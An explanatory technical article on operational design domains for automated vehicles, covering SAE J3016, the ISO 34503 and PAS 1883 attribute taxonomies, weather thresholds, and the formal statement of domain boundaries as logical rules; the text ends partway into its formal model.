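# Operational design domains: limiting the environment of a driving task that cannot be fully specified

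## What an operational design domain is and what it replaces

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a developer has designed an automated driving feature to work. For instance, a developer might state that a shuttle drives itself on one campus, in daylight and at low speed. Outside those conditions, the developer doesn't claim that the shuttle can drive, and either a human takes over or the vehicle stops. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016, gives the standard definition. SAE International, an association of aerospace and vehicle engineers, wrote the current text with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

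Safety engineers specify most machines by writing down what the machine must do in every case. Nobody knows how to do this for one central part of a self-driving car's task, which is recognising what is on the road.

### Why pedestrian detection resists specification

Braking shows what a full specification looks like. A car travelling at speed *v* on a surface with friction coefficient μ needs, once the brakes are fully on, a distance of roughly

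*d* = *v*² / (2μ*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. From 25 mph (about 11.2 metres per second) that comes to some 9 metres on dry asphalt, taking μ as 0.7, and some 64 metres on ice, taking μ as 0.1. An engineer can turn the formula into a requirement, drive the car on a test track and measure whether it passed.

Testing the requirement "detect every pedestrian" depends on answering a question from *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017): what is the specification for recognising a pedestrian? (ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles.) A complete answer would give necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning features that every pedestrian has and nothing else has. The rule "an upright figure on two legs" leaves out a wheelchair user and includes a shop-window dummy. Extra clauses can fix both cases, but others would remain,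 such as a person carrying a mattress. A detector's task is harder still because its input is a grid of pixel values, so the conditions would have to be defined in terms of those numbers.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* draws on evidence suggesting that people can give only partial rules for categories such as "pedestrian" and need examples for the rest. Partial rules can still remove some false alarms. If every pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall, software can discard any detection of a taller one. But this rule doesn't help find a pedestrian the detector missed.

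Developers therefore train a neural network on labelled examples and let it find the regularities itself. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that machine learning was attractive for perception because perception is hard to specify. It also rejects treating the training set as the specification. A training set is always incomplete, and it is not guaranteed to represent the inputs a car will meet on the road.

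Automotive safety engineers were discussing this problem by 2012, when Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues compared two kinds of driver assistance in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*. Anti-lock brakes and electronic stability control rest on physical models of the car's own motion that are complete enough for engineers to derive complete technical specifications from them. A system that reacts to its surroundings also needs a model that connects a word like "obstacle" to sensor data. Spanfelner and colleagues treat a specification as a function *f*: *I* → *O* from inputs to outputs, which is complete when every possible input has an output. No one can supply that function for object recognition, because no one can describe all existing objects and their classes. Engineers must generalise from samples, and the paper calls a model built this way "underspecified".

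They distinguish underspecification from ordinary crudeness in a model. An airbag controller, for example, uses acceleration to detect an accident. In a case that came before Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration as a crash and set off the airbag, which led to an accident. The model was too simple, but it was fully written down before anyone built the controller, so engineers could have examined it and estimated how often it would err. They cannot make that estimate beforehand for an underspecified model, even in theory. Even thousands of hours of classified driving video specify nothing about images outside the database.

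This breaks the chain of reasoning that ISO 26262 relies on, in which engineers derive requirements from safety goals, designs from requirements, and code from designs, checking each step against the one before. When the software specification consists only of samples, any program that handles those samples correctly meets it. Testing the program's parts adds little, because a neural network can fail to brake for a person even when every artificial neuron computes what it should.

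Spanfelner and colleagues suggest two ways to handle a function that cannot be fully specified, using the example of an emergency brake that relies on radar and may mistake a drinks can or a gully cover for a car. The developer can exclude the troublesome cases, say by having the brake react only to moving objects, or can gather statistics to show that dangerous mistakes are rare enough to accept. An ODD extends exclusion from a few objects to whole classes of road, weather and light. Someone still has to use statistics to show that mistakes are rare enough inside the domain.

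More recent work manages without the missing specification. *RBT4DNN* (2025) presents a method for testing neural networks that avoids writing formal requirements over pixels, on the premise that this is too hard. The method takes requirements in structured natural language, matches their terms to training images, fine-tunes an image generator on those images and generates new test images that fit the requirement's precondition. The requirements express only necessary conditions for correct behavior, so a network that satisfies one may still be wrong about something else. One requirement derives from a Virginia law against following another vehicle too closely, with "closely" read as a gap of two, three or four seconds.

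### The definition in J3016

SAE builds its definition on two other terms. The dynamic driving task (DDT) is the real-time work of driving. It includes steering, braking, watching the surroundings, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing when and where to travel. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform this whole task on a sustained basis. Pedestrian detection falls under a subtask J3016 calls "object and event detection, recognition, classification, and response preparation". J3016 gives no criterion for doing that subtask correctly. SAE states in the document, which is a taxonomy, that it imposes no requirements.

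The ODD consists of the operating conditions in which a developer has "specifically designed" a driving automation system, or a feature of one, to function. SAE gives as examples environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics". Because the definition refers to design, rain is outside the ODD of a feature designed for dry roads, even if the feature happens to cope with rain.

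Two of SAE's examples show how narrow a domain can be. In one, a vehicle operates only within a military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 mph. In the other, a driverless truck carries parts from a geofenced sea port (one with a boundary set on a digital map) to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Its ODD consists of the port and the roads on the prescribed route, in the daytime. A feature with a wider domain operates on controlled-access motorways in slow traffic and fair weather, where the lane markings are good and there are no roadworks. The weather or lane markings can briefly fall short of these conditions, and SAE does not treat every such lapse as an exit from the domain.

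The example specifies where, when and how fast the vehicle drives, but nothing about the pedestrians who would be on the military base. A soldier crossing the road at noon is therefore inside the domain, even if the soldier is carrying a kayak overhead.

Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, gives two technical reasons for excluding a condition from the operational design domain. The vehicle may not perceive well enough, as when bright sunlight strikes a camera at an oblique angle, or it may perceive well but be unable to act reliably, as when water or ice lengthens the stopping distance. Once the limits are stated, the developer must show that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If the evidence for safety inside the limits is too weak, Hawkins advises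 developers to consider restricting the conditions further. This is probably the most useful part of the method in practice, because a developer who cannot make the detector good enough for all roads can keep shrinking the set of roads until the evidence is adequate for those that remain.

### From "driving mode" to ODD

When SAE first issued its taxonomy, J3016, in January 2014, it used "driving mode" where it now uses "operational design domain". It revised the document in September 2016, June 2018 and April 2021. The 2021 edition, which is the current one, lists "driving mode" as a deprecated term on the ground that it is imprecise and "excludes many of the conditions that characterize an ODD". For example, "motorway driving" is plausibly a mode, but the term doesn't suit a combination of limits such as "within this fence, before dusk, below 25 mph".

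*SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes the decade of revisions as widening J3016's scope. The document began as a common vocabulary for technical work, then recognised the human roles in driving automation, and later covered fleet operations and remote assistance centres. SAE has kept it general throughout. In an interview about the latest revision (SAE, 2021), one of the people working on it described keeping J3016 at a "Constitution" level and leaving the detail to other task forces.

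The 2021 edition of J3016 is still current. ISO publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and lists no later edition. DIN, the German standards institute, records a revision project that began in August 2023 and has reached a committee-draft number, which is still some way from publication. The 2021 definitions remain in general use, and Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) still call J3016 today's prevalent taxonomy in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*.

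### Level and domain are separate axes

Most people know J3016 for its levels, which sort features by who does the driving.

| Level | Who performs the driving task | Who responds when the system cannot continue | ODD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver, while the system controls either steering or speed | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Driver watches and supervises, while the system controls steering and speed | Driver | Limited |
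| 3 | System | A human who stands ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | Unlimited |

Vehicles at Levels 3 to 5 have an ADS. The response in the third column is the fallback, which a Level 4 system must be able to carry out without human help. Waymo's cars are the familiar current example of Level 4, and Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take*, starts from them to explain why Level 5 is so hard to achieve.

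SAE J3016 treats the division of driving work between human and system as "orthogonal" to the conditions in which the system does its share. Adaptive cruise control, for example, performs the same part of the driving task whether its developer intends it for high speeds, low speeds or all speeds. For simplicity, SAE combines the two in a single scale of levels, which loses some information. "Level 4" alone could describe a vehicle that parks itself in a garage or one that drives across a city. Describing a feature at any level from 1 to 4 therefore requires both the level and the ODD, a pair SAE calls a usage specification.

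A feature has exactly one ODD, which can contain many conditions, and it operates as designed only when all of them hold. Driving on the military base in daylight at 30 mph is outside the ODD because it meets only two of the three conditions. A car can have several ODDs because it can have several features. SAE describes a vehicle with Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, each with its own ODD.

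When the level of automation is separated from the operational design domain, a higher level no longer implies a harder engineering problem. Driverless airport shuttles, which count as Level 4, have run for decades on fixed courses behind physical barriers, protected from weather and outside events. A Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and sometimes in bad weather, faces what SAE calls a "significantly higher technological bar", even though it can hand the driving back to a human. SAE therefore insists that the level numbers are names and do not rank anything. Kim and colleagues observe that people still use them as a ranking.

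Level 5 driving is not limited by an ODD, which SAE takes to mean that the system can drive anywhere in its region of the world, in all road conditions in which a typically skilled human could reasonably drive. A white-out snowstorm or a flooded road may still stop it. A Level 5 system may even have a geofence, provided the reason is legal or commercial. For example, a vehicle that can handle every road in the United States and stays out of Canada only because of Canadian law is still Level 5. According to Kim and colleagues, even experts may debate the line between Levels 4 and 5, because "unconditional" has its own definition and does not mean anywhere on earth. The definition of Level 5 replaces a list of conditions with a comparison to a competent human driver, which also seems hard to write down as a complete rule.

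Commercial motives can also shape ODDs below Level 5. SAE acknowledges in a footnote that an ODD may reflect revenue potential or the manufacturer's risk management as well as technical limits. So when a robotaxi service avoids a district, an outsider can't tell from that alone whether the cars would struggle there or the company expects too few passengers.

J3016 offers little guidance on how to describe a domain. SAE acknowledges that the standard gives less detail about the attributes of an ODD than about the roles of human and system, and Kim and colleagues report the complaint that its taxonomy neglects environments, infrastructure and contexts of use. ISO 34503, which circulated in draft as ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), covers how to describe the domain.

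### What the domain states and what it leaves open

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) gives a sample requirement that makes this substitution. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing, in their correct position, "under all conditions defined" in a separate specification of the operating context. The requirement gives the distance as a number, and a reader can look up the conditions in a list. But it has no such list for "pedestrians", and it does not determine which patches of pixels in a given camera image count as pedestrians.

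A little notation makes the exchange exact. Let *X* be every image that the car's camera could deliver, and let *f*\*(*x*) be the right answer for image *x*, meaning the positions of all the pedestrians in it. The requirement that one would like to place on a detector *h* is

*h*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*.

Nobody can write down *f*\*. Now let *D* be the ODD, and let *X*<sub>*D*</sub> be the images that can arise while the conditions in *D* hold. The requirement becomes

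*h*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*<sub>*D*</sub>.

Real requirements tolerate some rate of error, but this does not affect the argument. *X*<sub>*D*</sub> is smaller than *X*, perhaps far smaller, so the developer has less to cover with training data and tests. But *f*\* is still on the right-hand side, and it is no better specified than before. An ODD specifies where the task must be done, but not what doing it correctly means for each image. It also does not list the images in *X*<sub>*D*</sub>, because *D* describes roads and weather, and any stretch of road in any weather can produce an endless variety of images.

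A world is open, for a given system, if the system will meet kinds of things and events that nobody listed in advance, and closed if the list is complete. The airport shuttle's course is nearly closed because the barrier keeps pedestrians and stray objects off the track. For such a vehicle, the ODD nearly eliminates the recognition problem. A public street has no such barrier. A developer can restrict the street, the hour and the weather, but the vehicle will still meet people whose shapes and clothing nobody listed in advance.

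Simulation experiments in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) illustrate which conditions an ODD can handle and which it cannot. One experiment varied only the pedestrian's size. The system detected adults fairly consistently but repeatedly failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes. In another experiment, detection got worse when fog was set at 50 per cent, a density that could plausibly occur in deployment. These are small tests of one system (the fog experiment had five runs for each type of pedestrian), so the failures may not carry over to other detectors. Regardless of the exact results, the two conditions need different treatment. A developer can put fog outside the ODD and keep the vehicles parked until it lifts. The developer could perhaps exclude children from a fenced industrial site as well, but not from a city street, so the requirement on the detector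 itself has to mention them. In these experiments, that need became clear only after the detector had missed children.

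## The attributes used to describe a domain

A developer who excludes heavy rain from a domain has to state how much rain counts as heavy, in terms that a regulator, a city and a supplier will all understand the same way. ISO 34503, published in August 2023, provides a shared vocabulary. It is a taxonomy whose broad classes divide into narrower ones, down to single conditions such as rainfall rate or lane width. Each of these conditions is an ODD attribute, and a developer describes a domain by giving the permitted values of its attributes. The standard applies mainly to Levels 3 and 4.

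ISO drew on a British specification, PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). The specification had already arranged the attributes in almost the same hierarchy and given units and thresholds for many of the most specific ones.

### From three classes to single conditions

ISO 34503 groups the attributes of a domain into three top-level classes. Scenery covers the fixed things around the vehicle, dynamic elements covers the things that can move, and environmental conditions covers weather, light and data connections.

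| Top class | Class in ISO 34503 | Conditions that PAS 1883 lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scenery | Zones | Geofenced areas, school zones, traffic management zones, regions, places where tall buildings or foliage block signals |
| Scenery | Drivable area | Road type, geometry, lanes, signs, edge, surface |
| Scenery | Junctions | Roundabouts (five kinds, with or without signals), T-junctions, Y-junctions, crossroads, staggered and grade-separated junctions |
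| Scenery | Basic road structures | Buildings, street lights, bollards, vegetation |
| Scenery | Special structures | Bridges, tunnels, toll plazas, pedestrian crossings, rail crossings, automatic access control |
| Scenery | Temporary structures | Roadworks, detours, refuse collection, temporary signs |
| Environmental conditions | Weather | Wind, rainfall, snowfall |
| Environmental conditions | Particulates | Mist and fog, sand and dust, smoke, volcanic ash |
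| Environmental conditions | Illumination | Day or night, position of the sun, cloud, artificial light |
| Environmental conditions | Connectivity | Links to other vehicles and to infrastructure, satellite positioning |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic agents | Density, volume and flow of traffic, kinds of road user, emergency vehicles |
| Dynamic elements | Subject vehicle | The automated vehicle's own speed |

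Traffic lights and lifting bridges count as scenery even though they change, while a parked car counts as traffic. A wheeled bin at the kerb is harder to classify because it is neither built into the street nor travelling along it. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, or AVSC (2020), an industry programme linked to SAE, puts such objects in a separate class in its *Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain*.

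The drivable area has the most subcategories. Khastgir divides it into seven types, from motorways down to parking and "shared space", where vehicles mix with pedestrians. Its geometry has three parts: curves, slopes and the cross-section of the road. A sample domain in PAS 1883 allows motorways, A-roads and B-roads but not minor roads, requires at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide, and rules out gravel and cobblestones. AVSC gives 2.7 to 3.6 metres as the general range of lane widths in the United States, so this minimum alone would exclude most American lanes.

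Developers can stop at a higher branch instead of filling in every leaf, but PAS 1883 then makes them responsible for everything beneath it. A developer who permits "roundabouts" without further detail has promised that the vehicle can handle mini-roundabouts and double ones. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) uses the ISO tree more loosely. It assumes that a vehicle able to drive on a given type of road can also handle the lane markings, edges, signs and surfaces that usually occur there. This makes the description much shorter but leaves unclear whether the vehicle can handle a stretch where the markings have worn away.

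### Rain, light and fog in numbers

Rain can be specified precisely, but a precise figure can still leave out a lot. PAS 1883 and the AVSC guide both classify rainfall, and their figures are converted here to millimetres per hour.

| Label | PAS 1883 | AVSC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Light | Below 2.5 | Below 2.5 |
| Moderate | 2.5 to 7.6 | 2.6 to 7.6 |
| Heavy | 7.6 to 50 | Above 7.6 |
| Violent | 50 to 100 | No such class |
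| Cloudburst | Above 100 | No such class |

*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) reproduces part of the ISO taxonomy, including the same band from 2.5 to 7.6. The AVSC and British PAS 1883 schemes agree on light and moderate rain but differ on heavier rain. A vehicle whose domain includes "heavy rain" has to cope with a cloudburst under the AVSC classes but not under the British ones. PAS 1883 also lets developers choose other classes, so the label means little without its numerical range.

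A figure for rainfall intensity means little without a period of time. If 1 mm of rain falls in one minute and the shower then stops, the rate is 60 mm/h averaged over that minute, which PAS 1883 classes as violent, but 1 mm/h averaged over the hour, which is light. Khastgir therefore requires developers to state the interval and the area over which they define the intensity, and warns that the rain at the vehicle's position may be much heavier than the average. Wind speed has the same problem, and PAS 1883 asks for both an average, which it recommends taking over two to ten minutes, and a gust value, which is the peak of a three-second rolling mean.

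Light can be measured with a meter, but the word "day" can still be ambiguous. PAS 1883 defines daytime as more than 2,000 lux and night as less than 1 lux, with "low-ambient lighting" in between. AVSC gives 1,075 lux as typical of an overcast day, which is below the British threshold for daytime. A developer who limits a vehicle to "day" therefore needs to say whether that means the hours between sunrise and sunset or a reading in lux, because a lux limit could keep the vehicle parked for much of a northern winter.

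For fog, PAS 1883 uses the meteorological optical range, which is the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light from a standard lamp to 5 per cent of its original strength. If that range is *V*, the share of the light that survives a distance *x* is

0.05<sup>*x*/*V*</sup>

In fog with a range of 200 metres, about 47 per cent of the light from an object 50 metres away arrives, and about 22 per cent from one 100 metres away. This measure suits cameras, but Khastgir points out that visibility describes human sight and applies directly only to sensors that work at visible wavelengths, so the same fog may affect a radar quite differently. PAS 1883 classes snow by how far a person can see through it, with heavy snow meaning less than half a kilometre. It uses no instrument reading for snowfall because a meaningful rate is hard to measure.

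An attribute can be measurable without the vehicle measuring it. AVSC explains that when a developer lists "moderate rain", the phrase stands for how much the rain obstructs the sensors, and the developer is not promising that the vehicle will monitor rainfall. The phrase is meant to give people a reasonable idea of when the service will run. AVSC also requires the developer to define the ODD in terms that the system can identify or infer. Both demands are sensible, but a phrase that suits passengers is often not a quantity that a computer can check.

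### Attributes that need judgement

Speed and location are easy to check. The vehicle measures its own speed and can compare its position with a digital map, except where buildings or trees block the satellite signal. Other attributes seem just as definite when written down, but they require a judgement each time they are checked.

One attribute is the condition of the road surface. PAS 1883 lists wet roads, standing water and flooded roadways as separate conditions. According to its notes, flooding occurs when more water arrives than the drains can carry away, and standing water tends to collect in a dip. These two conditions are distinguished by their causes, but a camera detects only the water. Ice is even harder to detect, and AVSC warns that neither the human eye nor a vehicle's vision system may be able to make out black ice.

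AVSC grades road markings as good, fair or poor, and defines good markings as those "clearly visible under nominal conditions as defined by the ADS's ODD". This is circular, since a developer who uses the grade to describe the ODD needs the ODD to assign the grade. AVSC reasonably leaves out numbers because vehicles carry different combinations of sensors, and a sensor may clearly detect a marking that looks faded to a person. It concludes that the industry needs more experience before anyone can set numerical ranges.

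A map can show every tunnel and toll plaza on a route, but not temporary structures such as the roadworks a crew set up this morning. AVSC calls these "dynamic zones" and observes that crews often tape over or sandblast the old lane markings, which can leave gouges or streaks that look like markings. The vehicle must either receive a message that roadworks have begun or recognise them from the cones, signs and damaged tarmac.

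The kinds of road user in an ODD are themselves hard to specify fully, which is the difficulty the ODD was supposed to ease. ISO defines a vulnerable road user as a non-protected one "such as" a motorcyclist, cyclist, pedestrian, horse rider or person with reduced mobility, so its list is open. AVSC names ten categories of road user, and the tenth is "other vehicles", with golf carts and street sweepers among its examples. Neither document specifies how a computer should recognise a member of any category, nor is that its purpose.

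Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives the example of a system that may operate only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. In Shakeri's formal version, the clause about pedestrians becomes an attribute that is true whenever a pedestrian is on the road and that must be false. A map can confirm that the law bars pedestrians from a road, but only a working pedestrian detector can confirm that none is there. If a stranded driver gets out and walks along the carriageway, the vehicle is still inside the domain described in the sentence but outside the formal one, and it will not register that it has left the formal domain if its detector misses the driver. Where possible, it seems better to define a domain by facts the vehicle can establish without relying on the ability whose weakness the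 domain is meant to cover.

### Other ways to divide the same ground

Thorn, Kimmel and Chaka produced an early and influential scheme for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 2018. Its six main categories are physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, environmental conditions and zones. Much of the scheme reappears in ISO 34503 under different headings, with zones as part of scenery and connectivity as part of the environment.

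NHTSA, PAS 1883 and ISO all let a developer begin with general kinds of road, whereas AVSC recommends beginning with a map of particular routes. The developer records what those routes contain, tests the vehicle on them to find what it should avoid, and then writes a plain description of where and when it can drive. AVSC argues that labels such as "arterial" and "collector" are subjective, and that two roads with the same label can differ in countless ways that affect the vehicle. On a named route, an engineer can inspect every blind turn. The approach suits a managed fleet of Level 4 vehicles, for which AVSC wrote the guide. It would suit a privately owned car much less well, since its buyer may want to use it on any motorway in the country.

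The schemes also differ in what they leave out. AVSC includes operating hours and rush hour. PAS 1883 has no class for time of day and covers it only indirectly, through light and traffic density, even though J3016 names time-of-day restrictions in its definition of an ODD. PAS 1883 lists smoke and volcanic ash, which AVSC's section on weather omits. PAS 1883 mentions air temperature only as a suggestion in a note, while ISO gives it its own class.

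BSI, the British standards body, withdrew the 2020 specification on 25 March 2025 and replaced it with *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025). The new PAS 1883 explains how to use ISO's basic taxonomy instead of defining its own, and gives detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain over time and distance. It also adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users, which BSI evidently found inadequately covered in the ISO list. ISO 34503 remains in its first edition.

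Researchers still propose other arrangements. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a joint taxonomy by Mendiboure and colleagues, who compared existing schemes and arrived at six classes, including "vehicle capabilities". Shakeri would presumably object to that class. He argues that even the name "ODD taxonomy" is a mistake, because the taxonomy describes the surroundings that any vehicle might meet, which he calls the operational domain. An ODD is the part of those surroundings for which engineers designed a particular system. Fitting a better camera may enlarge the system's ODD, but it does not change the surroundings that the taxonomy describes.

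### ODD, TOD and COD in one London park

ISO also distinguishes the target operational domain (TOD), which is the set of conditions in the place where someone intends to deploy the vehicle, from the current operational domain (COD), which is the set of conditions immediately around the vehicle at a given moment.

PAS 1883 includes the example of the Capri project's off-road trial in Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, London. The trial's ODD allowed only shared space, with wind of up to 15 metres per second, rain of up to 10 mm/h, and light or moderate snow. It permitted cracks in the surface but not potholes, and excluded ice and flooding. The project could not have expressed its rain limit with the standard labels, because 10 mm/h lies near the bottom of the "heavy" class.

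The TOD was the park, including any weather, crowds and surfaces the vehicle could meet there during the trial. The COD at some moment might have been dusk, wet paving, 4 mm/h of rain and a group of schoolchildren ahead. If the rain had then strengthened to 12 mm/h, the COD would have moved outside the ODD, even if the vehicle had stayed still. It would have remained inside the TOD, because heavy showers are normal in London.

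ISO's account of how the ODD and the TOD relate is unsettled. In Clause 5 of the standard, ISO first states that the TOD will often be a superset of the ODD, meaning that the place contains everything the vehicle can handle and more. Two paragraphs later, ISO writes that one can generally expect the ODD of any system operating in a TOD to be a superset of the TOD. It then adds that either may contain the other, depending on the design. The draft that ISO circulated in 2022 had only the opening part of this discussion, with a diagram of how the ODD, TOD and COD relate. The published clause adds the later paragraphs and omits the diagram.

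The conflicting statements probably come from two uses of the term "TOD". If a city council writes a TOD as a requirement for bidders ("the shuttle must run in rain of up to 10 mm/h"), every acceptable vehicle needs an ODD that includes all of it. If the TOD means the conditions that will actually occur in the park, no ODD is likely to include them all. ISO uses the term in both ways. It also gives a city council's procurement definition as an example of an ODD, which adds to the confusion. ASAM, an industry association developing a computer-readable language for ODDs called OpenODD, warns against this failure to separate the real world from what a system can handle.

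On the realistic reading, neither the TOD nor the ODD need contain the other. The park could have a cloudburst, which the Capri ODD excludes, and the ODD permits moderate snow, which might never have fallen in the park during the trial. The conditions that matter for safety are those in the TOD but outside the ODD, because the vehicle will meet them without having been designed for them. ISO calls for risk mitigation wherever such conditions exist.

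ISO says in clause 5 that, in practice, a definition "will not be exhaustive enough" to cover everything a deployment area may contain. It says developers should therefore define the boundary objectively and equip the vehicle to fall back when it crosses that boundary. This works for rain of 12 mm/h, because rainfall is a listed attribute and the value is above the permitted range. It works less well for a condition that isn't listed. If nobody thought to include volcanic ash, there is no limit for a reading to exceed, and the vehicle can drive into an ash cloud while every listed attribute is in range.

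ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive, so it asks that a description be complete only for the attributes on its list. The description must place every value of each listed attribute inside or outside the domain. Developers can meet this requirement, and a computer can check it, but the description can still omit attributes that its writers didn't think of.

The scope of the ISO standard also excludes requirements for monitoring the attributes. The 2020 edition of PAS 1883 required an automated system to monitor its ODD attributes while driving but did not cover how, and BSI left monitoring requirements out of the 2025 guide too. A description can therefore follow the taxonomy exactly and still rely on attributes that the vehicle cannot sense.

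### What the lists tend to miss

Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?*, drew up their own lists after working on various autonomous vehicle projects. NHTSA's 2017 guidance named road types, geography, speed and weather, and ended with "other domain constraints". In their experience, these other constraints were extensive and hard to list without having encountered them.

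Some of Koopman and Fratrik's additions concern the place. Drivers in a given city have customs for negotiating who goes first, and a vehicle that doesn't account for them will misinterpret what other cars are doing. Some places have blue stop signs. Authorities may impose temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation. Koopman and Fratrik also include how up to date the map is and how often to expect rare things such as toll booths and police stops. The developer has to decide whether each of these is rare but permitted or outside the domain. Hawkins repeats these factors in guidance for developers.

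The longer lists cover objects and events, which Koopman and Fratrik treat as a separate dimension from the ODD. Their objects include street festivals, outdoor dining, funeral processions, draft animals, spilled cargo and low-flying aircraft. They also list harmless things that a sensor may mistake for obstacles, including a bouncing drinks can, a steel bridge joint and a cloud of dust. The events include a civilian directing traffic, a passenger in distress, a chair left in the road to reserve a parking space, and an attempted carjacking. Most of these could occur on a dry road at noon, within the speed limit and inside the geofence. ISO's class of "traffic agents" covers the individual cars and people in a funeral procession, but not the fact that they belong together or that a considerate driver wouldn't cut through them.

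Koopman and Fratrik acknowledge that a narrow domain shortens the lists. A shuttle on a fenced campus can probably ignore draft animals. Koopman and Fratrik are more wary of leaving an item off the list for a city street because it seems unlikely. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day covers 100,000 miles daily, so an event that occurs once in a million miles will happen to one of them about every ten days.

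Combining attributes adds to the difficulty. PAS 1883 alone lists seven types of drivable area, eight surface conditions including dry, six levels of rain including none, four of snow including none, thirteen of wind on the Beaufort scale and three of light. These give 52,416 combinations, without counting other road users. Many are impossible, such as a cloudburst on a dry road, but many others remain, and Koopman and Fratrik warn that two conditions can be dangerous together even when engineers have dealt with each separately. Khastgir gives similar but milder advice about high rainfall combined with strong wind.

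Koopman and Fratrik call their list "almost certainly incomplete" and add that getting every item on it right would still not establish that a vehicle is safe. They hoped that companies would pool what they had learned in a public master list, so that nobody would suffer a loss from a hazard that someone else already knew about. A shared list can do that, but it will not include a new kind of hazard when a vehicle first meets it.

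## Writing the boundary as rules that can be checked

Suppose a developer limits a small driverless shuttle to two-lane urban roads up to 50 km/h, by day, in no more than light rain, and at a lower speed when the road is wet. The ISO taxonomy has a category for each of these terms, but two engineers could still disagree about whether the shuttle is inside its domain. The description doesn't define "day" or specify the lower speed, and 50 km/h could be either the shuttle's own top speed or the road's speed limit.

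An example in ASAM's 2021 concept paper for OpenODD, its computer-readable language, shows why a vehicle's own speed and the speed of surrounding traffic need separate attributes. A city expects traffic at up to 60 km/h, and a vehicle can drive itself at up to 50 km/h. ASAM concludes that this difference does not rule out using the vehicle there, provided it can cope with other traffic moving at 60 km/h. For the shuttle, 50 km/h will refer to its own speed.

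### From a sentence to a formula

ISO sets out a format for definitions in Clause 12 of its standard, covering inclusion, exclusion and conditional statements. An inclusion names conditions inside the domain ("urban roads"), and an exclusion names conditions outside it ("no motorways"). A conditional makes the limit on one attribute depend on the value of another ("at most 30 km/h when the road is wet"). ISO asks for the boundary to be objective, so the shuttle's developer has to choose figures and units.

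| Attribute | Possible values | Rule for the shuttle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Road type | Urban, rural, motorway | Urban |
| Lanes | Whole number | 2 |
| Own speed | km/h | At most 50 |
| Daylight | True from sunrise to sunset, otherwise false | True |
| Rain | mm/h, averaged over ten minutes | Below 2.5 |
| Surface | Dry, wet | If wet, own speed at most 30 |
| Smoke | None, present | No rule |

The vocabulary has seven attributes, and the developer has written rules for six of them. Joined together, the rules make one formula, called φ here:

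φ = (road = urban) ∧ (lanes = 2) ∧ (speed ≤ 50) ∧ (daylight = true) ∧ (rain < 2.5) ∧ (surface = wet → speed ≤ 30)

The sign ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "if … then". A conditional is true whenever its first half is false, so the last clause has no effect on a dry road. The formula φ is either true or false once each attribute has a value.

Without the conditional, each attribute would have its own range, and every combination of permitted values would be acceptable. The conditional excludes speeds between 30 and 50 km/h on wet roads. A developer who could write only separate ranges would have to limit the shuttle to 30 km/h in all weather or allow 50 km/h on wet roads.

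Joining two domains raises a similar problem. Suppose the shuttle also has to reach its depot at night, along a single-lane private road at 15 km/h. The developer can write a second formula, ψ, for the depot road and count the shuttle as inside its domain when φ or ψ is true. Merging the two domains attribute by attribute (one lane or two, day or night) would wrongly allow the shuttle onto city streets after dark. In ASAM's example, a motorway domain for sunny weather is joined to an urban domain that also permits rain, and the combined domain permits rain only on the urban roads.

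People make small errors when they turn prose into formulas. Shakeri translates "up to speed of 60 km/h" as a speed *less than* 60, which excludes a vehicle doing exactly 60. ASAM's concept paper defines "too cold" as below 20 °C in its text and in one of its two trial notations, but as below −20 °C in the other. A human reader would probably query either figure, but a computer will apply whichever one it is given.

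Named categories can also leave gaps between them. In one of ASAM's examples, heavy rain means more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm, and in another, light rain means less than 5 mm/h with drops smaller than 1 mm. If a developer adopted both definitions, rain of 6 mm/h in half-millimetre drops would be neither heavy nor light. A rule permitting only light rain would exclude it, but a rule forbidding only heavy rain would allow it. The shuttle's rule avoids this gap by using the rainfall rate directly.

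### The formal model

The formula applies to attribute values, and the shuttle drives through a street. To connect the two, let *w* be the state of the world around the shuttle at one moment, with everything in it. Let *a* be a description function, which takes *w* and returns the list of attribute values:

*x* = *a*(*w*)

On a dry street at noon, with the shuttle doing 45 km/h, *x* might be (urban, 2, 45, true, 0, dry, none). The ODD is then the set of all lists for which the formula is true:

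*D* = { *x* : φ(*x*) is true }

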